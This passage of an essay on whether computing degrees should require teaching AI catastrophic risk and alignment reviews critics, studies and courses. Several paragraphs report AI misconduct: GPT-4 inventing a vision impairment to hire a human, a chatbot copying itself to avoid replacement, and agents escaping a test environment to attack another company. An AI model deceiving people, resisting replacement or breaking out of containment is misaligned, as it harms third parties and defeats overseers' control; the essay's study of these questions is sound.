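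The third argument is that alignment has become ordinary technical work. Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, begins with a problem from voting theory. Suppose developers ask three equally large groups of people to rank a chatbot's answers X, Y and Z. The first group prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and the third prefers Z to X and X to Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can agree with the majority on all three pairs, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. If developers train a model on scores for these answers, they have to overrule the majority on at least one pair.

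Undergraduates could follow this argument as easily as many proofs they already study. It is a good argument for requiring students to learn some alignment, but it doesn't involve catastrophe, so it leaves open whether they should also be required to learn about catastrophic risk.

### Is the danger still speculative?

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender contrast "imaginary scenarios" of extinction with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. They call much of the research behind warnings of extinction junk science. According to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks at the start of 2026.

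Some of the best-known evidence for loss of control deserved suspicion. Quanta Magazine looked into two stories that famous speakers had told large audiences. In one, GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a human worker and claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 did make up the excuse, but researchers had told it to hire someone and given it an account and a false name. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid being replaced. Researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost" and then given it an email that explained both the replacement and how it might copy itself.

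Quanta Magazine published that essay in April 2026. In July, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents that were supposed to be working in a secure test environment. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts how the agents worked together to break out and then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Google announced that its models had hacked three companies in May. The same month, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards, for purposes that included cyberattacks and developing biological weapons.

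AI systems have therefore acted outside people's control on real computers, and people have tried to misuse them for some of the purposes that the warnings described. None of these incidents caused society-wide harm, and the claim that more capable systems would do so is still a forecast. The incidents also don't show that AI systems want to survive, the claim that Quanta Magazine's essay mainly disputed, but a security engineer can decide how to contain AI systems without settling that question.

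After these incidents, CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue" is very real* (2026) summarized the view of a Carnegie Mellon professor who specializes in AI security: the risk of AI going rogue is real, but dire warnings are misplaced. An instructor who agreed could still teach loss of control to every student, using the July incident much as earlier courses used the Therac-25. In 2022 the lack of real cases was a reasonable ground for leaving the topic out of a required course, but it is a weak one now that these incidents have happened.

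### Does it take attention from people harmed today?

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and other critics argued that fear of rogue AI drew attention away from harms such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru said in The Washington Post's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this argument into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems, all of which hinders action on present harms. They found no evidence that such talk increases hype and investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment, and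 they note that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no news about AI or five headlines about its catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second of three experiments, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest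 experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance.

Although a person can worry about two things at once, an hour a university spends teaching one topic is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the experiments, which leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and institutional agendas. The critics therefore have a stronger case about curricula than about public opinion.

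CS2023 has 270 core hours, three of them for AI's applications and impact on society. If a department used one of those three to teach catastrophic risk, it would probably spend less time on bias and privacy. It could instead take the hour from the other 267, in which case students might lose a class on sorting algorithms.

One ordinary AI course shows that teaching about catastrophic risk and about more immediate risks can grow together. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) compares the 2023 and 2026 versions of an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell. In 2023, ethics was an official aim of the course but "in practice nominal". In spring 2026, the 46 students began with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that puts making paperclips above everything else. They then wrote two to three pages connecting the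 game to ideas such as instrumental convergence and the limits of human oversight. Over the next three weeks, they did three group exercises on the ethics of using AI in teaching and learning.

When time ran short later in the term, Pisan dropped a plan to have students build a language model from scratch and used the classes for team projects. The course thus lost a technical topic, while its coverage of both ethics and alignment grew. This is only one course, and its ethics exercises were about AI at university, so Gebru might reasonably ask what students learned about AI in mortgage lending.

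### Does it advertise AI companies?

Critics also suspect that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI by making it seem very powerful. Quanta Magazine calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute responded that technology companies promote fear to "manufacture public trust".

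This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a company can be sincere and still profit from the publicity. It also doesn't cover everyone who gives such warnings. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and other people without the executives' financial interests signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Admitting that its own agents attacked another company is also an odd way for a company to advertise, although it may impress some investors.

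The danger in a classroom is that students will hear only the companies' account. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) has an instructor who works part-time for OpenAI, and the course scheduled a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Students can learn a lot from such a session if they come prepared to challenge the guest. An instructor could prepare them by assigning OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4 puzzle story together with the researchers' transcripts. The published account omits the prompts and the human help, and students could work out how much those omissions change the story.

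### One subject or two?

Some people argue against choosing between present harms and catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, whose author had reviewed 383 papers on AI safety with Balint Gyevnar, argues for keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while prioritizing risks that people can already measure and reduce. Bengio wants a single regulatory framework for all of AI's harms, centered on human rights. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, AI-generated misinformation might weaken a country's response to a pandemic.

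*Failure modes of teaching AI safety* advises teachers to present sexist and racist algorithms as misalignment that is already happening. This works well for a hiring program that learned from prejudiced decisions when its designers wanted it to pick the best applicants, but badly for face recognition that does exactly what the police want and helps them watch people who have done nothing wrong. If a course taught every harm as a gap between what designers wanted and what they got, students might never ask whether the designers should have wanted it. Roth's voting problem is a better way to teach these harms and misalignment together, because students have to decide whose preferences the model will overrule as well as how to train it.

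Combined teaching is harder if the researchers who could provide it rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They labeled each paper by whether its keywords came from the safety list, the ethics list or both, and each author by their papers.

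| | Safety only | Ethics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same field. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers.

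The gap is probably real, but these figures make it look wider than it is. Just over half of the repeat authors had used terms from both lists, and the 83.1% figure for links within a field seems to leave them out or assign each of them to one field. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their field. If there are only two groups, those shares imply about 36 links between the fields and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. That puts 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, within a field, with no third group counted.

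The method also creates some separation, because writing a safety paper together makes both people count as more safety-focused. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific people, as it might in any field.

Nobody appears to have made a similar measurement for teaching, but the course lists suggest a partial split. AI ethics syllabi rarely give much space to catastrophic risk. Conversely, none of the 13 sessions in Harvard's fall 2026 course has bias, fairness or privacy in its title, although some cover regulation and the economy. Exceptions include Columbia's 2018 course and Stanford's CS 120, which cover both subjects. One instructor can combine them by changing the readings, which is much easier than persuading two groups of researchers to write papers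 together.

### Why required courses lag behind

*As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, 2026) reports that student interest in AI safety is surging and that schools are rushing to prepare for new careers, so lack of interest isn't a good explanation for leaving catastrophic risk out of required courses. Departments can meet the demand with electives, though, without changing their required courses.

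The best-supported reason against requiring it is that degrees are already crowded. For *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2022) surveyed 138 computing instructors, nearly all in the United States, and 68% agreed that including ethics takes a substantial amount of their time. One said that making room might mean having "to remove a topic or two". But of the 42 who left ethics out of the course they described, 60% said no specific barrier had stopped them. Some thought technical material mattered more, or that ethics had nothing to do with their course, so for them a full timetable was partly a matter of priorities. The survey covered ethics in general. Catastrophic risk would presumably be harder to add, since fewer instructors see it as part of their subject.

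There is also evidence of a shortage of trained instructors, although less of it concerns catastrophic risk. According to *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*, 95% of 56 large computing departments named a lack of faculty as the main obstacle to teaching more AI. In the same survey, 60% did not require an AI course for a general computing degree, so even a lecture on catastrophic risk in every AI course would miss many of their students. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 67% of instructors felt able to teach ethics, but many of them would probably feel less sure about alignment, given how many academics in Field's survey barely knew the term.

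The guidelines' ten-year revision cycle does not fully explain why they leave out alignment. The public warnings about extinction came in spring 2023, months before the CS2023 committee finished its work, and the committee could still have listed alignment as an optional topic. Individual teachers can cover the topic without waiting for the guidelines, as Pisan's course shows, though some have to wait for their own department. One instructor told Smith and colleagues that only the curriculum committee could change the course.

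Scepticism among staff is mild. Academics in Field's survey gave an average of 3.27 out of 5 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, only slightly above the midpoint. They gave 3.95 to the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. Only 17% of all the experts thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. These are views about research, and no study has tested whether departments with more sceptical staff teach less about catastrophic risk, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

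The last explanation is that alignment research developed largely outside computer science departments. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that much of the early work took place in online communities and separate research centers, such as the institute that became MIRI, and that experimental research expanded only after 2014. Professors had little reason to assign blog posts as required reading. Some student organizers also kept their distance from professors. The founder of Stanford's alignment group wrote in 2022 that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

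Paul Edwards, who helped create a Stanford class on human extinction with a section on AI, told The Washington Post that the online forums were an "alternate universe" that bypassed academic review. He considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI, but ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. The history is a good explanation for the late start of university courses but a weaker one for their absence from the required curriculum in 2026, because by then professors at several major universities were teaching alignment from published research.
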